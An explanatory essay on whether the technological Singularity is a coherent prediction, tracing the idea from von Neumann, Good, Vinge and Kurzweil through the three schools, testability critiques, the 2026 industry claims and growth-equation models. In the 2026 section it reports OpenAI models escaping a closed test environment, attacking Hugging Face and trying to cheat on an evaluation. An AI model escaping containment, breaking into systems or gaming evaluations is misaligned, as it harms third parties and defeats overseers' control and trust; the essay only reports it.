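# Is the Singularity a coherent prediction, and will it be postponed or never occur?

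## What is meant by the Singularity, and where did the idea come from?

The technological Singularity is a predicted point at which machine intelligence improves so fast that human affairs change beyond recognition. In the best-known version, people build a machine that is better than they are at designing machines, that machine designs a better one, and progress becomes too fast for anyone to follow. The mathematicians John von Neumann, Stanislaw Ulam, I. J. Good and Vernor Vinge developed the main forms of the idea between the 1950s and the 1990s. The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized it with a 2005 book.

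Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches people across most intellectual tasks. Writers draw that line in different places, so their predicted dates for AGI are not always comparable. A superintelligence is an AI system far beyond the best people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Most accounts of the Singularity require superintelligence and treat AGI as a stage on the way.

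The capital letter distinguishes the predicted event from a mathematical singularity, which is a point in time at which a quantity in a model becomes infinite. For example, the formula 1/(10 − t), where t is the time in years, equals 0.1 at the start, 1 after nine years, 10 after 9.9 years and 100 after 9.99 years. At ten years it has no finite value. The Singularity could happen without anything in the real world becoming infinite, and writers adopted the word for different reasons.

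### Von Neumann's remark

The word comes from Ulam (1958), *John von Neumann*, an obituary written for the American Mathematical Society. Von Neumann, one of the founders of game theory and of electronic computing, had died in February 1957. Ulam, his friend, recalled a conversation with him about the "ever accelerating progress of technology" and changes in the way people live. These seemed to be leading towards "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form.

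Ulam's account consists of this one undated sentence. He did not put it in quotation marks, although he had quoted von Neumann in the sentence before, so it is unclear whether Ulam or von Neumann chose the term. In a December 1957 letter to the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, Ulam described the first draft of the memoir as hasty and still uncorrected. A good deal of later writing relies on this one recollection.

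What drives the change in Ulam's sentence is technology in general. There is no thinking machine in it. "Essential singularity" is a term from complex analysis for a point near which a function settles towards no value, not even infinity. Ulam did not explain the choice, but another passage in the memoir may help. Von Neumann's knowledge of history, he wrote, shaped his forecasts through "a sort of analytic continuation", the mathematician's way of extending a function beyond the region where its values are already to hand. A singularity is a place where that procedure breaks down. Read like this, the remark concerns the limits of forecasting more than the height of any curve. (Ulam added that von Neumann's forecasts were mostly very good before and during the Second World War, and that the calamity he thought extremely likely soon afterwards did not come.)

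Von Neumann also thought about machines that build machines, though in a different context. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, quote his work on automata, which was not published until 1966. He held that machines below a critical level of complication can only make machines simpler than themselves, while those above it can make more complex ones, in a process that "can become explosive". He never defined complication precisely, and Ulam's memoir does not connect this theory with the conversation about a singularity.

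### Good's ultraintelligent machine

Good, a British statistician, made the explosion central to the idea. *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early arguments (Muehlhauser, 2012), dates his first description of the mechanism to 1959. It also quotes Alan Turing's earlier prediction, from 1951, that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". In an early sketch, Good (1962) began with a machine that had the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He supposed that for many times the money one could probably build the equivalent of a human baby, and for a small percentage more, a baby Newton. One could then educate the machine, teach it its own construction and ask it to design a larger and far more economical successor, and an explosive development in science would follow.

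*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) contains the most quoted version of the idea. It defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

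Good also answered two objections. The first came from a science-fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job. Good replied that the machine could instead improve itself by gradually acquiring new equipment. The second came from the British scientist B. V. Bowden, who said on television in 1962 that building a machine only as intelligent as a person would be pointless, because people can already produce human brains more easily by having children. Good agreed that such a machine would be uneconomical, but he thought it "fairly probable" that anyone who could build one could get ultraintelligence for double the cost.

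The argument depends heavily on that reply, because it requires the step from human level to far above it to be cheap, and Good offered no evidence for his factor of two. It also requires every later step to work. If a machine can design a better machine, the result is one improvement. An explosion requires each new machine to yield a further improvement that is large enough, and comes soon enough, to keep the sequence going. Good treated this as obvious, and the philosopher David Chalmers later tried to spell out the missing premises.

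Good's own word was "explosion", and he expected it to transform society "in an unimaginable way". He was hopeful, and opened his paper with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. But he conceded that its value could be positive or negative, and that the human race might become redundant.

The mechanism is now usually called recursive self-improvement, meaning that AI systems help to build their successors, with or without human involvement. Zhang and colleagues use a stricter sense, in which a system must improve its capacity to improve itself. A chess program that gets stronger by playing against itself would not qualify, because it gets no better at designing chess programs. In their account, recursive self-improvement sets off an intelligence explosion, and the Singularity is the hypothetical end state. Each stage could occur without leading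 to the next. AI systems might help to build their successors for decades without an explosion, and an explosion might stay confined to laboratories and leave most of human life much as it was.

Good guessed better about the machine's design than about much else. He expected a very large artificial neural network, a web of simple connected units loosely modelled on nerve cells, which would learn from reward and correction somewhat as a child does. Leading AI systems today are networks of this general kind, though they lack the miniature radio transmitters he proposed for the connections. Some terms in the current debate come from how developers build and test these systems. A parameter is an adjustable number in the network, and people often compare it with a synapse, the junction between two nerve cells. Training means adjusting the parameters until the network performs well. Compute is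 the computing power developers use to train AI systems, run them and test research ideas. A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare systems with each other or with people.

### Vinge's opaque wall

Vinge, who taught mathematics at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction, combined Good's idea of an intelligence explosion with von Neumann's term "singularity". In a 1983 column for the magazine *Omni*, he compared the coming transition to the knotted space-time at the centre of a black hole. He set out the idea more fully in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a paper for a symposium co-sponsored by a NASA research centre, where he argued that technology was about to create entities with greater than human intelligence and that the human era would end shortly afterwards.

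The reason is a change in what drives progress. Animals adapt no faster than natural selection works, but humans can simulate possibilities in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such simulations much faster still would leave humans as far behind as humans have left other animals. They would also have no reason not to create even more intelligent minds, on an even shorter time scale.

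Vinge chose "singularity" because this would be "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He drew partly on the experience of science fiction writers. He reported that those who took care with technical detail had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future". They could once set their fantasies millions of years ahead, but now their most diligent extrapolations reached the unknowable in the near future. Vinge noted that von Neumann had apparently been thinking of ordinary progress. Vinge himself considered superhuman intelligence essential to the Singularity, and thought that without it there would only be a glut of technical riches that people never properly absorbed.

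He named four ways in which superhuman intelligence might arise:

- Researchers develop computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- Large computer networks, together with their users, "wake up" as a superhumanly intelligent entity.
- The links between computers and people become so intimate that the users themselves count as superhumanly intelligent.
- Biologists find ways to improve the natural human intellect.

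Only the first of these relies on AI alone. The second and third involve people, and the fourth needs no thinking machine. Vinge called the human-centred approach intelligence amplification and thought it was very likely easier than pure AI, because evolution has already solved the hardest development problems in humans. He guessed that a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could probably already get top marks in any written intelligence test. His suggested projects ranged from chess tournaments open to teams of humans and computers to direct connections between nerves and electronics. He thought the internet was advancing faster than anything else on his list and might bring on the Singularity first. He had hoped that intelligence amplification would also prove clearly safer than pure AI, but admitted that he could not show this. One of his reviewers had pointed out that amplifying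 individuals would create a rather sinister elite.

Vinge also distinguished two meanings of "smarter than human". A weakly superhuman mind is a human-equivalent mind running very fast. A strongly superhuman mind differs in kind, though he conceded that it was hard to say precisely how. He doubted that a dog's mind, run at enormous speed for a thousand years of dog time, would produce a single human insight. The distinction affects how well the word "singularity" fits. Very fast minds of a familiar sort would produce many inventions quickly, but people might still understand each of them given time. The claim that human models fail altogether is much more plausible for strong superhumanity, which is also harder to describe.

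### Kurzweil's accelerating curve

Ray Kurzweil started from trends in technology, especially computing. *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) defines the Singularity as "a future period" in which technological change is so rapid and so deep in its effects that it transforms human life irreversibly. This differs from Vinge, who described the Singularity as a point. Kurzweil also borrowed from the physics of black holes, but he used a different feature of them. A black hole alters the patterns of matter and energy as they accelerate towards its event horizon, the boundary from behind which nothing returns. Kurzweil wrote that the approaching Singularity is similarly already transforming every institution and aspect of human life.

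In his questions and answers on the book, Kurzweil attributes the Singularity to the continuing acceleration of information technology and the ability of machines to share what they know instantly. Machine intelligence first matches human intelligence, then far exceeds it. People are part of this change because tiny robots in the body and brain enhance human intelligence and merge it with the machines'. The publisher's description of his later book, *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), puts superintelligent AI in the 2030s and uses "Singularity" for a later stage, the direct connection of human brains with AI by 2045. In Vinge's usage, the Singularity would have happened some years before that, when AI became superintelligent.

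Kurzweil's case rests on the difference between linear and exponential growth. Linear growth adds the same amount in every period, while exponential growth adds the same percentage. A quantity that starts at 1 reaches 21 after twenty years if it grows by 1 each year, and 1,048,576 if it doubles each year. People tend to expect linear growth, so exponential growth surprises them. Kurzweil told *The Christian Science Monitor* for "Progress at light speed" that people hardly notice such growth in its early stages, and that the "explosion" comes only at the end.

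The explosion is partly an effect of how one looks at the curve. A quantity that doubles every year grows at the same rate, 100 per cent a year, in its first year and its twentieth. Exponential growth also never becomes infinite at a finite date, so a steady exponential trend contains no mathematical singularity. On Kurzweil's account, any break in history has to come from what machines can do once they pass some level, and he has to argue for that level separately.

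### Three doubts

The four accounts may not predict the same thing. Suppose that biotechnology and robotics remade human life within a decade, but no mind surpassed human intelligence. Ulam's sentence would describe this well, but Vinge would deny that the Singularity had happened. Suppose instead that machines designed ever better machines while most people's lives went on as before. Good's intelligence explosion would have happened, but Ulam's singularity would not, because human affairs as we know them would have continued. The same future could therefore confirm the prediction on one account and refute it on another, which casts some doubt on its coherence, whatever the evidence shows.

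Other skeptics accept that the Singularity will come but dispute the timing. Good thought the machine would more likely than not arrive in the twentieth century, but it did not. Vinge himself warned that the software would probably take many false starts, and that machines might become self-aware only well after their hardware had overtaken the brain. He also reported that participants at a 1992 workshop disagreed about the size of the hardware gap. One minority thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Another suspected that single neurons compute far more than most people assumed, in which case computers might fall short by a factor of ten billion.

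The most radical doubt is whether the Singularity will ever happen. Vinge took seriously the possibility that it would not, and described what that would look like. Engineers would fail to automate the increasingly complex work of designing computers, and the long rise in hardware performance would level off. There would be some very powerful machines, but nothing would ever "wake up" and no runaway would begin. He thought people would probably remember the period as a golden age, and that it would also be the end of progress. He did not believe people could choose this outcome, because every advance in automation gives an advantage to whoever has it, and a law against it would only ensure that someone else got there first.

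## Do the definitions add up to one prediction that could be tested?

Vinge described what the world would look like if the Singularity never came, so his version of the prediction can at least turn out to be wrong. But the word as people now use it may not refer to a single prediction. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, found nine meanings in the literature, and some of them conflict. In one, technology grows exponentially or faster, while in another, growth follows an S-shaped curve and the Singularity is the point where it begins to slow down. Writers also disagree about how long the change would take and whether it would start with a small group or involve the whole economy.

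Sandberg saw three main groups among these meanings: accelerating change, a horizon beyond which prediction fails, and an intelligence explosion leading to superintelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had described much the same three groups two years earlier.

### Three schools

Yudkowsky (2007) called them schools of thought, and gave each a modest core claim and a more ambitious strong claim.

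| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates he named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technological change feeds on itself, so people who judge by the recent past expect too little of it. | Change follows smooth curves, typically exponential, so one can predict fairly precisely when new technologies such as AI will arrive. | Kurzweil, John Smart |
| Event horizon | Technology will soon improve on human intelligence, and the future will then differ in kind from the past. | Only an equally intelligent mind could know what a superhuman mind would do, so the future after that point is absolutely unpredictable. | Vinge |
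| Intelligence explosion | Minds smarter than people can use their intelligence to make themselves smarter still. | Each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, and the process reaches superintelligence before it meets physical limits. | Good, Yudkowsky |

A person can hold all three core claims at once, and Yudkowsky thought they supported one another, but the strong claims conflict. Suppose a forecaster extends Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to 2099 and describes life in that year. Suppose also that machines become smarter than people before then. If the strong event-horizon claim is right, nobody can foresee what happens after that point, so the description of 2099 is worthless even if the curve is accurate.

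The same forecast conflicts with the intelligence explosion for a different reason. It depends on progress staying on the curve that human engineers produced. If machines took over the research, they would work at the speed of transistors instead of nerve cells, and the computers forecast for 2099 would arrive much sooner.

Yudkowsky gave no example of a conflict between the event horizon and the intelligence explosion, but the story Good answered, about the machine that feared for its job, provides one. An explosion requires superhuman machines to keep choosing to build or become better ones. If nobody can know what a superhuman mind would do, nobody can rule out that it would refuse, so the explosion can't be predicted.

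The event-horizon school can avoid this conflict by claiming less. Yudkowsky illustrated its strong claim with IBM's chess computer, Deep Blue. To predict its moves, a person would have to play as well as it did. But a much weaker player could still predict that it would win. Similarly, people might foresee that superhuman minds would improve themselves without foreseeing how. Hal Finney's bleaker analogy, in *Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998), is that a posthuman is to a human as a human is to an insect. If so, people could understand posthumans no better than insects understand human society. This may be too strong, since people in the chess example at least know that there is a game and what counts as winning. But if the school rejects Finney's analogy, it must drop "absolutely unpredictable" from its claim.

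Yudkowsky complained that people mashed the three schools into "Singularity paste". The transhumanist writer Michael Anissimov thought the word "Singularity" had lost any useful meaning because of its competing interpretations, according to Futurismic's *The three schools of Singularitarianism*.

### A common template

In *Singularity Hypotheses* (2012), Eden, Steinhart and colleagues looked for what careful versions of the hypothesis have in common. Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* takes a three-part template from their work: a quantity, a claim that its growth will accelerate, and a claim that this acceleration will lead to a discontinuity in human history. In the version Thorstad considers, according to a *Summary* of his paper, the quantity is the general intelligence of artificial agents. It would grow at an accelerating rate for a sustained period, until it exceeded human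 intelligence by orders of magnitude.

The template leaves out some futures that many people would call a Singularity. Sandberg describes a model in which machine intelligence rises by the same amount every year. If human abilities lie between 95 and 105 on some scale, and machines start at zero and gain 5 points a year, then every machine is below every human for nineteen years, and people barely notice the differences between these weak machines. Two years later the machines have overtaken everyone. This would feel like an explosion and might well transform history, even though progress never accelerated.

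Accelerating change easily meets the first two parts of the template. The quantity might be the number of calculations per second that a dollar buys, and its growth accelerates because each year adds more than the year before. But exponential growth alone doesn't provide a discontinuity. Tyler, in *Against The Singularity*, remarks that it is what happens when mice find a pile of grain. The school has to add a threshold and say what effect crossing it will have.

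A lasting slowdown in the trend would count against accelerating change, and so would passing a threshold without the predicted effect. Kurzweil's version makes a slowdown harder to use as evidence. As Sandberg summarizes it, each technical method provides exponential growth until it is exhausted, and then a new method takes over so that growth can continue. A slowdown might therefore be a pause between methods. To make the claim testable, its defenders would have to specify how long such a pause may last.

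The event horizon definition fits the template badly. It includes a discontinuity but doesn't need an accelerating quantity, because a single superhuman mind could make the future unpredictable after decades of steady progress. One could add a quantity by measuring how far ahead forecasters can predict with reasonable accuracy. That distance should shrink as machines approach human intelligence and collapse once they pass it. The event horizon school would be wrong if superhuman machines existed and forecasters still predicted the main features of the next decade about as well as before.

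Tyler expects the distance to grow, because better data and bigger computers improve people's models faster than the world gets more complicated. He adds that the details of the far future have always been unpredictable, so the horizon recedes as people approach it and does not mark any event. He gives no measurements, and Vinge's evidence for the opposite view was largely the experience of science fiction writers.

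The intelligence explosion comes closest to a testable prediction. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) define intelligence as the power to achieve goals across many domains, divided by the resources used, though whether intelligence is a single quantity is a separate dispute. Yudkowsky's strong claim also includes a number, the average number of further improvements that each improvement triggers. If it is 0.9, one initial improvement leads to ten in total and the process dies out. If it is 1.1, the fiftieth round alone produces about 117. It would be strong evidence against this school if machines did nearly all the work of designing AI and progress still did not speed up.

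The test also depends on which feedback loop is meant. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes an explosion driven by better software alone, one that also needs better chip technology, and one that needs faster chip production as well. If better software alone did not produce an explosion, that would refute the first version and leave the other two open. Each version is easier to test than the general idea, but someone could still believe the general idea after one version failed.

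Eden's *The Technological Singularity* (2016) later narrowed the template by replacing the open choice of quantity with superintelligence. The common characteristics became superintelligence, acceleration and discontinuity. Eden also wrote that traditional intelligence tests would become meaningless for minds so far above the human level. That makes the prediction hard to test, because the tests would fail where the most important growth is supposed to occur. Researchers could still measure effects, such as how quickly new discoveries appear, but they would then be testing a claim about discoveries rather than intelligence.

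### The charge of prophecy

Some critics object that forecasts of this kind are prophecy presented as science. Perone (2017), in *The same old historicism, now on AI*, bases this objection on the philosopher Karl Popper's attack on historicism, the belief that history follows laws of development that can be used to predict humanity's destiny. In 1945 Popper asked whether any social science could support such sweeping predictions. He also observed that prophets are unlikely to be exposed, because they can always retreat to more modest predictions, and "the boundaries between these and augury are fluid". Perone says he objects to people presenting the forecasts as scientific results, not to the forecasts themselves.

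The charge is serious against the strong form of accelerating change, because Kurzweil treats technological progress as a continuation of biological evolution and predicts the future from a law that governs both. This is very close to what Popper described. The charge has less force against the intelligence explosion, which is a conditional claim. Its conditions may be false, but they do not depend on a law of history, and engineers can look for evidence on each.

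Perone also quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker, who wrote in 2008 that "there is not the slightest reason to believe in a coming singularity." Pinker argued that being able to imagine a future does not make it likely, and he recalled the domed cities and jet-pack commuting that people imagined when he was a child. His complaint is about evidence, and it is hard to reconcile with the complaint about prophecy. The prediction of domed cities was clear enough for anyone to see that it failed. If the Singularity is like that, it is a meaningful prediction that is unlikely to come true.

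One reply to the charge is that a vague label can cover precise claims. Even Tyler, who calls the label "bad marketing masquerading as science" and would rather speak of an intelligence revolution, considers the intelligence explosion a reasonable concept with a good name of its own. He thinks the explosion began long ago and is spread over many years. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy, Part I*, also concedes that some supposed singularities are implausible or incoherent, and that the pulp versions are not scientific hypotheses.

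The reply helps only those who specify which claim they mean and set a deadline for it. The claim that machines will one day set off an intelligence explosion has no deadline, so waiting can't refute it. Eden, Steinhart and colleagues reported a prediction of radical change "before the middle of the 21st century", which can be refuted once that date passes, if someone first decides what counts as radical.

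### The claims of 2026

In 2026 several AI industry leaders said that the Singularity was near or had already begun. In May, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said humanity was in the "foothills of the singularity", according to The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*. Elon Musk wrote on X that "We are in the Singularity". Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said "We are now, like, in the singularity" in an interview that the Relentless podcast published on 25 July.

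The Week dates Musk's post to a few weeks before the interview. Wallstreetcn's *奥特曼马斯克豪言：我们已进入奇点！AGI加速窗口已至*, a Chinese report from 26 July, puts it only three days earlier, which is more plausible because Musk was answering a list of events that included some from 20 and 21 July. The list mentioned a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old problem in mathematics, and an attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The models had escaped from a closed test environment and were trying to cheat on an evaluation. In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, Marcus cites similar statements Musk made in January and as early as 2017.

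Altman had explained his view at more length in a June 2025 essay called "The Gentle Singularity", which draws on all three schools. TechRadar's *We are past the event horizon* takes its title from the essay and quotes Altman's image of a long climb up an exponential curve. Maginative's *Sam Altman says the Singularity is Here, and it's Disappointingly Boring* quotes his description of AI's help with AI research as "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". Altman also speculated about 2035, when people might solve high-energy physics one year and begin to colonize space the next. He thought living through it would probably feel "impressive but manageable".

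This is consistent, because Altman keeps something like the core claims and drops the strong ones. He thinks people can still make guesses about life past the horizon, and in the July interview, according to Wallstreetcn, he said progress was gradual and not explosive. But the template requires a discontinuity, and a gradual change that people can manage has no obvious one. It is also hard to say what would count against his claim. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, notes that on Altman's view, people could treat each new capability as another sign that the transformation has arrived.

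Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the industry, replied that, as far as he knew, none of these executives had defined the term. He then tried several definitions. He said technology had not grown beyond human control, because people could still shut the systems down. People had not merged with AI through brain-computer interfaces, and he did not think they had lost the ability to see ahead. To test for Good's ultraintelligent machine, he used ten tasks from an earlier bet about AGI and counted at most two that current systems could do.

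Marcus checked one meaning of the word after another, although his subtitle says that nobody knows what it means. The results depend on when the check is made and who judges it. The ten tasks include Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries, according to Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity*. Some weeks after Marcus's count, OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, as *Is This the Singularity?* recounts. A list of tasks does not settle whether such a result qualifies. Good's definition is far stricter than any list of ten tasks because it covers all intellectual activities.

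In *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI* (2026), Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney tested Altman's claim against one definition and argued that he is wrong. According to Srugim's *מאסק ואלטמן*, an Israeli report on the dispute, they took two conditions from Vinge: systems that continually improve themselves, and intelligence clearly above the human level. They found neither condition met. They wrote that current models do not learn as they work, and that the model that broke into other companies' systems was exactly the same afterwards.

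The two conditions fairly describe how Vinge expected AI to bring on the Singularity, though his definition concerns the failure of old models of the world, and some of his routes to it involved enhanced humans. The argument about learning is weaker than it looks, because Good's loop runs from one machine to its successor, so a model that never changes could still help build a better one. Hoque, in *Frankenstein has left the laboratory, says the man selling Frankensteins*, gives the example of AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that has found better algorithms for training the Gemini models it runs on. A better reason to deny full recursion is that people still direct the work. Der Spiegel (2026) reported that humans decide which part of the code the AI should improve, and Hoque notes that Altman and the AI company Anthropic do not claim full recursion.

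Riemer and Peter also hold, as The Week reports, that there is "no single ladder" on which to rank humans and machines. If so, nobody could show that machines had passed the human level overall, and Riemer and Peter's second condition could never be met. Altman would then be wrong at any later date as well as in July 2026, whatever machines could do by then.

The neuroscientist Anil Seth thinks that people will be able to identify the Singularity only in hindsight. He told Live Science that from any point on an exponential curve, the curve looks impossibly steep ahead and flat behind. Feeling that the critical moment has arrived is therefore poor evidence that it has.

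The philosopher Nick Bostrom compared it to falling into a black hole. A traveller who crosses the event horizon is permanently cut off from the rest of the universe, yet "everything still seems the same as before", he told Business Insider, as The Week reports. If he is right, the normality of daily life in 2026 neither supports nor refutes Altman and Musk, since life would seem normal with or without a horizon. The comparison suggests a better test, which is whether people can still turn back. The analyst Brian Jackson told Quiroz-Gutierrez that OpenAI was still able to shut its models down after the Hugging Face attack. That is some evidence that people had not passed a point of no return in July, though it is much easier for one company to stop its own test than for a whole industry to turn back.

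## Is there a quantity that could run away, and what would its growth look like?

An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in some quantity. Riemer and Peter hold that there is no single scale of intelligence. If they are right, it is unclear what would be rising, and a growth curve is not a prediction unless it specifies what is growing.

### The objection that intelligence is not one scale

Kelly (2017), a technology writer, argues that intelligence is a bundle of many abilities that vary separately, and that engineers who improve some of them have to accept less of others. A squirrel can remember where it left several thousand acorns, which no person can do, and nobody has found a test that ranks a parrot, an octopus, a blue whale and a gorilla by intelligence. He thinks the usual picture of intelligence as a single scale, like loudness in decibels, is as mistaken as the old ladder of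 evolution. That picture puts small animals at the low end, geniuses further up and machines soon far above both. Kelly therefore considers "smarter than humans" a meaningless phrase, and he expects a growing variety of unfamiliar minds instead of one rising curve.

*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* calls the picture that Kelly attacks the "linear model" and notes that predictions of an intelligence explosion sometimes rely on it, though they don't always need to. *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, accepts that intelligence may have many dimensions but argues that comparisons can still be meaningful. Playing center field takes several separate skills, such as running, throwing and hitting, and every major-league center fielder is better at it than the post's author because each is better at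 every one of those skills. Machines could surpass people in the same way, one ability after another, with no single date on which they overtook them.

A reader of the post objected that people agree on which skills a center fielder needs but not on which skills intelligence requires. Also, if one system is better than another at everything, we can rank them but not measure the gap between them, so we can't tell whether progress is speeding up.

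François Chollet, who created the Keras neural-network library, made a different objection in the same year. Yudkowsky quotes his essay at length in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). Chollet argued that intelligence belongs to a whole situation, including a body, an upbringing, a culture and a set of problems. He suggested that a human brain in an octopus's body might not survive a few days. He concluded that tuning the brain alone could not raise intelligence indefinitely, just as speeding up the conveyor belt cannot raise a factory's output indefinitely. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell made a similar point in a talk summarized in *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021). She called it a fallacy to think that intelligence exists only in the brain, and another to think that it can be described "purely", without the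 goals and limitations of a particular agent.

Chollet also appealed to the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no problem-solving method beats chance across all possible problems. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson was "profoundly annoyed" by this and called the theorem trivial. It averages over every conceivable world, including worlds without patterns. Yudkowsky used a coin to explain why that matters. A rule that always gives heads a 73 per cent chance is perfect for a coin with that bias and poor for most others. Laplace's rule of succession, which gives heads a chance of (M + 1)/(M + N + 2) after M heads and N tails, estimates the bias of any coin from its past flips. After 150 heads and 75 tails, it gives about 67 per cent. But it can't detect that a coin is strictly alternating, which a person would soon see. In the actual world, some learning methods are more general than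 others, even though none is best in every conceivable world.

Yudkowsky conceded that any mind needs some experience of its situation, but denied that it must need a lot. He cited the program AlphaGo Zero, which surpassed all human play at the board game Go after playing itself for three days. The example is a weaker guide to science than it looks, because Go has exact rules that let a computer produce as much experience as the program needs, while experiments on living cells are slower than simulated games.

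The strongest reply to both Kelly and Chollet is that the explosion needs only one ability, which is designing machines. Good's argument would work if that ability alone kept improving and feeding back into itself. An AI system could be very bad at controlling an octopus's body or remembering acorns and still design a better AI system.

Some recent models start from AI that can already do research as well as a person, and track only its computational efficiency, not its intelligence. Efficiency here means how much AI labour a given stock of chips supplies, so if it doubles, the same chips can run twice as many artificial researchers. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026) writes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that such a model describes an efficiency or labour explosion, not strictly an intelligence explosion. He regards it as something of a lower bound, since the artificial researchers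 could also work on making AI more intelligent.

There is therefore at least one candidate for a quantity that could run away. But the objection still partly holds, because designing AI itself requires several skills, including writing code, choosing experiments and judging the results, and one weak skill could hold back the rest. A system could also excel at AI research without being a superintelligence, which would excel at everything else too.

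### The problem of units

Researchers also have to choose a scale for the ability they measure. Ord's example is chess. Programmers usually rate chess programs in Elo points, and the difference between two ratings determines the odds that one player beats the other. A lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, and a lead of 800 means 100 to 1. A program that gains 50 points a year improves linearly in Elo, but its odds against an opponent of fixed strength grow exponentially, by about a third every year. The percentage of games it wins against that opponent levels off as it approaches 100. The shape of the growth therefore depends on the scale, and Ord leaves open whether any one scale is the natural one.

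The problem affects another of Kelly's arguments. He found no evidence that AI was getting exponentially better, only that people were putting exponentially more resources into it. When he asked Kurzweil about this, Kurzweil said that AI rises by levels, and that each extra level takes an exponential improvement in computation and complexity. Kelly thought this was almost the opposite of an explosion. But levels may be related to complexity as Elo points are to odds. If so, the same progress is linear when measured in levels and exponential when measured in complexity.

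If a quantity becomes infinite on a certain date, its logarithm becomes infinite on the same date. Ord therefore thinks that whether growth has a mathematical singularity depends much less on the choice of units than whether it is faster than exponential.

### Growth below, at and above the exponential

The simplest model of the feedback loop is the equation dA/dt = kA^p, where A is capability, dA/dt is its rate of growth, and k is a constant that sets the pace. The growth exponent p (Ord writes r) determines how strongly the speed of progress depends on current capability. Doubling capability doubles the speed of progress if p is 1 and quadruples it if p is 2.

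To solve the equation, one moves everything containing A to one side, which gives dA/A^p = k dt, and adds up both sides from the starting level A₀. If p is 1, the result is A = A₀e^(kt). For any other p it is

A^(1−p) = A₀^(1−p) + (1 − p)kt.

The table starts each curve at A = 1, with k = 1 per year.

| Growth exponent | Solution | After 1 year | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 + t | 2 | 11 |
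| 1/2 | (1 + t/2)² | 2.25 | 36 |
| 1 | e^t | 2.72 | about 22,000 |
| 2 | 1/(1 − t) | infinite | no value |

When p is below 1, capability rises forever but its percentage growth rate falls. When p is exactly 1, the percentage rate stays the same. When p is above 1, growth is hyperbolic. The right-hand side of the general solution falls to zero at time A₀^(1−p)/((p − 1)k), and because the left-hand side is A raised to a negative power, A becomes infinite at that time.

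With p = 2, capability reaches 2 after 6 months, 10 after 10.8 months and 100 after 11.9 months, and it becomes infinite at 12 months. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before (six months, then three, then one and a half), so infinitely many doublings fit into a year.

An exponent only slightly above 1 also makes capability infinite in finite time, but growth at first looks almost exponential. With p = 1.1, capability reaches 2.87 after one year, compared with 2.72 under exponential growth. After five years it reaches 1,024, compared with 148, and after ten years it becomes infinite.

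An exponent above 1 can arise even if discoveries keep getting harder. Ord traces this result to a standard equation from the economics of growth, dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β). L is the number of researchers and δ is their productivity. The exponent λ accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work, and β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. With a fixed number of human researchers, the growth exponent is 1 − β, which is below 1. If the researchers are AI systems, their number is compute multiplied by A. With compute held constant, the growth exponent becomes 1 + λ − β. This is above 1 when λ exceeds β, that is, when the returns ratio λ/β is above 1. Economists dispute whether it is.

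These curves are smooth, but real discoveries arrive one at a time. In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) model separate improvements that arrive at random, and faster as capability rises. Their example uses a growth exponent of 1.39 and an initial pace equivalent to one doubling every 4.5 months. In the smooth version, capability becomes infinite after 16.7 months. In the random version, if each improvement adds 1 per cent, this almost always happens between 15.5 and 17.9 months. If each improvement doubles capability, nine cases in ten fall between 9.7 and 31.9 months.

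Li and colleagues also calculate how soon an observer could distinguish this acceleration from steady exponential growth. They assume an ideal observer, who has a record of each improvement and knows the exact acceleration to look for, and they allow a 5 per cent error rate. If each improvement raises capability by 1 per cent, the observer needs 130 of them, which takes about 6.6 months and leaves about 10 months before the curve becomes infinite. If each improvement doubles capability, nine are enough, but they take 17.3 months on average and leave 1.7 months. A few large breakthroughs would therefore give much less warning than many small improvements. Real observers would do worse, because they see product releases and papers instead of a complete list of improvements.

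In *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025) hope to detect a runaway by estimating p directly from benchmark scores and resource use. If capability grows at least as fast as the equation with p above 1, it becomes infinite no later than the date given by the formula above. They write that the estimate of p does not depend on how one weights the benchmarks or rescales the individual losses, which are measures of error. This is hard to reconcile with the units problem. The curve 1/(1 − t) has a growth exponent of 2 and its square has an exponent of 1.5, even though both always rank AI systems in the same order.

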